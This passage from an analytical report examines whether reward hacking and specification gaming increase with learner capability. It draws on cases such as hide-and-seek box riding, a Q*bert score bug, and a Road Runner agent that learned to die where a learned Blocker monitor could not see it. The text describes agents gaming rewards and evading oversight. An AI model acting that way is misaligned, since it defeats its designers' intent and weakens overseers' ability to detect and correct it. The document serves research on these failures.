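We can be highly confident in the verdict on interference during training only for the setting that Beigi and colleagues studied. They measured both the gameable and the complete scores, and they compared models of different sizes. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters and was far from able to solve every problem honestly. For models that are only asked to do a task, the evidence doesn't settle whether more capable models interfere more or less, because instructions and earlier training can outweigh differences in capability.

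The medium grade for hidden cheating is based on reports of what happens when training penalizes visible cheating. Extending those findings to larger or better-reasoning models is a guess.

| Behaviour | Situation | Verdict for a stronger model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted code | Asked to do a task within its reach | Avoided | Medium |
| Fitted code | Trained or selected on visible tests, with the task within its reach | Indifferent | Medium |
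| Fitted code | Trained or selected on visible tests, with the task beyond its reach | Found faster | Low |
| Interference | Trained on a gameable score, with problems it cannot always solve | Found faster | High for network size, up to 14 billion parameters |
| Interference | Only asked to do the task | No single direction | Medium |
| Hidden cheating | Trained with a penalty for cheating that the judge notices | Made subtler | Medium for more training, low for other kinds of capability |

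## Checking the procedure against other exploits

Most of the verdicts so far rest on payoffs or on analogy, because few people have rerun the famous systems with stronger learners. Some other exploits allow a more direct check, because the experimenters kept training and recorded what changed. The ones checked here come from a simulated game of hide-and-seek and from the Atari games Q*bert, Road Runner and Pong. All of these results were public before anyone applied the six questions to them, so a match with the procedure's verdicts is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be.

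### Riding boxes in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents, hiders and seekers, in an arena with boxes and ramps that the agents could move and lock in place. At each step, the hiders gained 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite score. The only other scoring rule was a penalty for leaving the arena. Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and neither team scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

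| Games played so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters |
| Later still | Hiders lock every box before building |

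Riding a box depends on a flaw in the simulator. An agent could push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground, so a seeker that climbed a locked ramp onto a box and grabbed the box could ride it across the arena. Baker and colleagues list this among the unwanted behaviours that exploit small inaccuracies in their design. It is a mild case of specification gaming, since the seekers do find the hiders. But the designers wanted skills that would make sense in a physical world, and riding a box this way would not.

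Under the scoring rule, seekers locked out of a shelter for all 144 scoring steps lose 144 points. If a seeker rides a box in after 60 steps and keeps the hiders in view from then on, its team loses 60 and gains 84, for a total of 24. The score depends only on who can see whom, so riding a box carries no penalty. But the exploit is hard to discover, because a seeker has to fetch a box, climb onto it from a ramp and hold on before riding earns any points. The procedure classifies it as "found faster", a category that includes exploits a weaker learner would never find.

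The outcome agrees with the procedure, though box riding took a long time to appear. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage. Elsewhere they report that their standard system needed 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach that stage, a little slower than the figures in the table. At the same speed, 380 million games would take about four days, so someone who stopped after two days would not have seen any box riding.

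Weaker versions of the system did not get even that far. Halving the batch size (the amount of experience processed before each update) made little difference to the number of games needed, but training never converged at a quarter or an eighth of the standard size. In another version, the network that estimates future reward could see only what the agents could see. With the same amount of computation, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps.

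Unlike the earlier cases, this one has an opponent that also learns. Once the hiders locked every box, the seekers could no longer ride them, although nobody had repaired the simulator. The hiders' reward kept falling afterwards, so the defence was incomplete. Baker and colleagues think teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything.

### One very high score in Q*bert

Evolution strategies are a simple way to train a game-playing network without calculating how each action affected the score. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a version from the 1970s. In each round, it made 798 randomly altered copies of a network with 1.7 million parameters, let each copy play, and averaged the 50 best, giving more weight to the higher scorers. They compared it with a newer method from OpenAI on eight Atari games, running each method three times per game.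 They report that after five hours the older method had found bugs in one game that gave unprecedented scores.

The table gives the average scores at Q*bert, with the runs in order of score. The hours assume 800 processors.

| Method and training time | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, 1 hour | 8,000 | 6,625 | 5,850 |
| Older method, 5 hours | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |
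| OpenAI's method, 1 hour | 8,275 | 1,400 | 1,250 |
| OpenAI's method, 5 hours | 12,775 | 5,075 | 4,300 |

The average of 263,242 comes from 30 test games, with a standard deviation of 433,050. If the agent got about 10,000 points in each ordinary game and the same high score in all the others, it must have scored about a million points in roughly a quarter of the games.

That is far more than these networks earned in any other way, and the game's score does not penalize using a bug, so the prediction is again "found faster". The outcome is consistent with this, but only one of the three longer runs reached such a score. (The run that averaged 16,673 may also have used an exploit, but its score alone is not enough to tell.) It is also unclear how the points from the bug compare with what an excellent player could earn without it. A player who could earn more than a million points within the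 time limit would not need the bug, so the verdict gets medium confidence.

### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird chased by a coyote and scores by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that learning agents often discover. The agent dies at a precise moment on Level 1 and so repeats part of that level, where it scores more than it would on Level 2.

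Suppose the repeated stretch is worth 2,000 points, and Level 2 is worth 500 to the agent as it plays now but 5,000 after long practice. The agent scores more by dying, so it never gets that practice. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck. They say the ordinary game gives agents a reason to avoid these deaths, but their agents never became good enough to learn it. The procedure therefore predicts "avoided" for a learner that can master Level 2. Saunders and colleagues did not try a stronger learner on the ordinary game, so the check excludes that prediction.

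Continuing to train an agent on a modified game tested a different prediction. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and blocked any action that was about to lose a life on Level 1. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person and took over, replacing actions it recognized as fatal and penalizing the agent for choosing them. The agent still gained the extra points from any death the Blocker missed. When detection reduces reward and a learner can find a way to avoid detection, the procedure predicts "made subtler".

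The early version of the Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames, deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no supervision. The agent had found that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. That position looks different from the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker missed it. This exploit was harder for the Blocker to detect, but the agent didn't need any insight into the Blocker to find it. Saunders and colleagues describe the process as a random search for images that the Blocker would misclassify.

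They then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training examples and retrained it. The agent's death rate fell from one in every 500 frames to one in every 10,000. Without supervision, the agent died once every 200 frames.

### An endless rally in Pong

The check excludes the endless Pong rally, which sometimes occurred when the reward model was fitted only to early comparisons, because the fix did not involve a change in the learner. Christiano and colleagues fixed it by collecting comparisons throughout training, which changes the reward.

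The payoffs are also unknown. If the faulty reward model assigned no reward to winning a point, an endless rally and a win would earn the same, and the verdict would be "indifferent". Any reward for winning a point would give a player skilful enough to do so a reason to end the rally.

### Predictions and outcomes

| Exploit | Payoff against the intended route | Prediction | Outcome | Confidence |
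|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek, riding boxes | Higher while boxes are unlocked | Found faster | Appeared after 380 million games | High for training time |
| Q*bert, bug | Far higher than the other play observed | Found faster | In one of three runs after 5 hours | Medium |
| Road Runner, early Blocker | Higher if the Blocker misses the death | Made subtler | New version after 16 million frames | Medium |
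| Road Runner, ordinary game | Probably lower than skilled play | Avoided | Not tested | Low |
| Pong, endless rally | Unknown | None | Not tested | None |

All three tested predictions were correct, but they give the procedure only limited support, since a simpler rule that more training brings more gaming would also have predicted them. The ordinary version of Road Runner could distinguish the procedure from that rule, because there the procedure predicts less gaming.

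The Bank Heist loop is still the best evidence that some exploits disappear as agents become more skilled, since agents trained for much longer appear to have stopped using it. An early test can therefore mislead, either by finding an exploit that later training probably removes, as in Bank Heist, or by missing one that later training adds, as in hide-and-seek.

### How a sorting goes wrong

People can easily mistake the result of one run for a tendency. Six runs at Q*bert lasted the full five hours, and the agent found the bug in only one of them. A researcher who had made just one of those runs would probably have missed the bug, and one who had made the successful run might have concluded that the method always finds it. Retelling makes this mistake more likely. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) mentions the endless Pong rally as an example of a badly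 specified reward, but omits that it happened only sometimes and under one way of collecting comparisons. Repeating a run from different random starting points exposes the error, but three runs are often too few. If an exploit develops in 30 per cent of runs, three runs will all miss it about a third of the time, and ten will all miss it about 3 per cent of the time.

Published lists of striking failures can mislead in a similar way, because they leave out learners that ignored an open loophole. The sign of this error is that nobody can say how many learners had the same opportunity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the October 2026 review, acknowledges that its 19 studies probably over-represent striking results, since they were chosen partly for their influence. It adds that this makes its cautious conclusion safer, because even a favourable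 selection produced only weak evidence. That is reasonable for judging how good the evidence is, but it does not help estimate how common gaming is or whether it grows with capability.

The review's ratings suggest that the two studies of reward hacking can support only limited conclusions. Three raters judged whether each study really measured reward hacking, whether it covered the main forms, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They gave a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, which trained models on increasingly gameable tasks, "proceed with caution" on all three questions. A 2025 study of reasoning models by Bondarenko and colleagues got "reasonable" on the first and "caution" on the others. One rater marked the 2025 study "insufficient" on the first question, and a second such vote would have reduced the whole study to "speculative". The review's overall verdict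 on reward hacking is "weakly plausible". Stricter scoring lowers it to "speculative", and more generous scoring does not raise it. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the ratings concern whether the behaviour occurs at all, not how it changes in stronger models.

Another mistake is to credit a stronger learner with giving up an exploit when the environment has changed. Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which hiders protected food from seekers, and they expected the hiders to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not yet move, and boxed them in. Whether this counts as gaming is debatable, since it did protect the food. In the standard version, a penalty discouraged hiders from going near the walls after the preparation time, and the trick appeared after about 70 billion steps of experience. When the penalty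 applied throughout the game, the hiders took about 140 billion steps to learn to stay near the middle and push the seekers away with a long box. A test that ended at 100 billion steps would have wrongly suggested that the exploit was gone. Longer training can expose this error, as it did in Road Runner, and so can running the stronger learner in the original environment.

When developers change capability and safety training together, the effect of one can hide the effect of the other. These invented figures give the share of tasks on which a model cheats.

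| Model | Old safety training | New safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 10% | 3% |
| Larger | 30% | 9% |

A developer who moves from the smaller model with old training to the larger model with new training sees cheating fall from 10 to 9 per cent. But with either kind of training, the larger model cheats three times as often as the smaller one. Seeing this requires results for the larger model with old training and the smaller model with new training, which developers seldom publish. The choice of benchmark can add to the confusion. The review cites earlier work which found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one.

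Incompetence can also look like gaming, as it did in some of the *SpecBench* programs that failed hidden tests. Saunders and colleagues told the two apart by comparing their agent's deaths in Road Runner with its reward. Before the agent found its new exploit, deaths rose sharply several times, but reward fell each time, so the agent was playing badly. After 16 million frames, deaths and reward rose together. If a supposed exploit lowers the proxy reward, it is probably a mistake, and a stronger learner should make it less often.

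The last error is to assume that no new strategies will appear because none has appeared for a long time. In hide-and-seek, about 270 million games passed between the first locking of the ramps and the first box riding, more than twice as many as had been played before the ramps were locked. A researcher tracking only which strategies had appeared would have had good reason to think that no more would follow. Pan and colleagues found similarly sudden changes in behaviour when they enlarged their networks. The error becomes visible only when the new behaviour appears, so a verdict should state the largest network or the longest training that anyone has tried, and be treated as less certain beyond that point.

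### A cheap way to raise a low grade

The verdict on ordinary Road Runner could be tested easily, without any new training. A laboratory that already has weak and strong agents for the game could run them again, count their deaths on Level 1, and record the points that follow each death. It could also start the same agents on Level 2 to measure how many points they can earn by playing on. The results would show whether dying on Level 1 or playing on earns more points, and how weak and strong agents differ. Both are needed for high confidence in the verdict.

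If the procedure is right, the stronger agents will die less often on Level 1 and score more in total. If they score more but die just as often, the exploit has survived, and the assumption about which route has the higher return is probably wrong. The agents would need the same discount factor and treatment of large rewards, because either can change which route has the higher return. Saunders and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and did not clip rewards in this game.

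Checking Pong would take a little training. The first step is to recreate the faulty reward model from early comparisons and use it to score clips of rallies and of winning shots, which would show how much reward each earns. The second is to train small and large networks on that same model, which would have to stay frozen. Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of an Atari run at about $25 in 2017, so ten runs at each size would have cost about $500. In the version that produced the endless rallies, a program supplied the comparisons, so nobody would have to be paid to watch clips.
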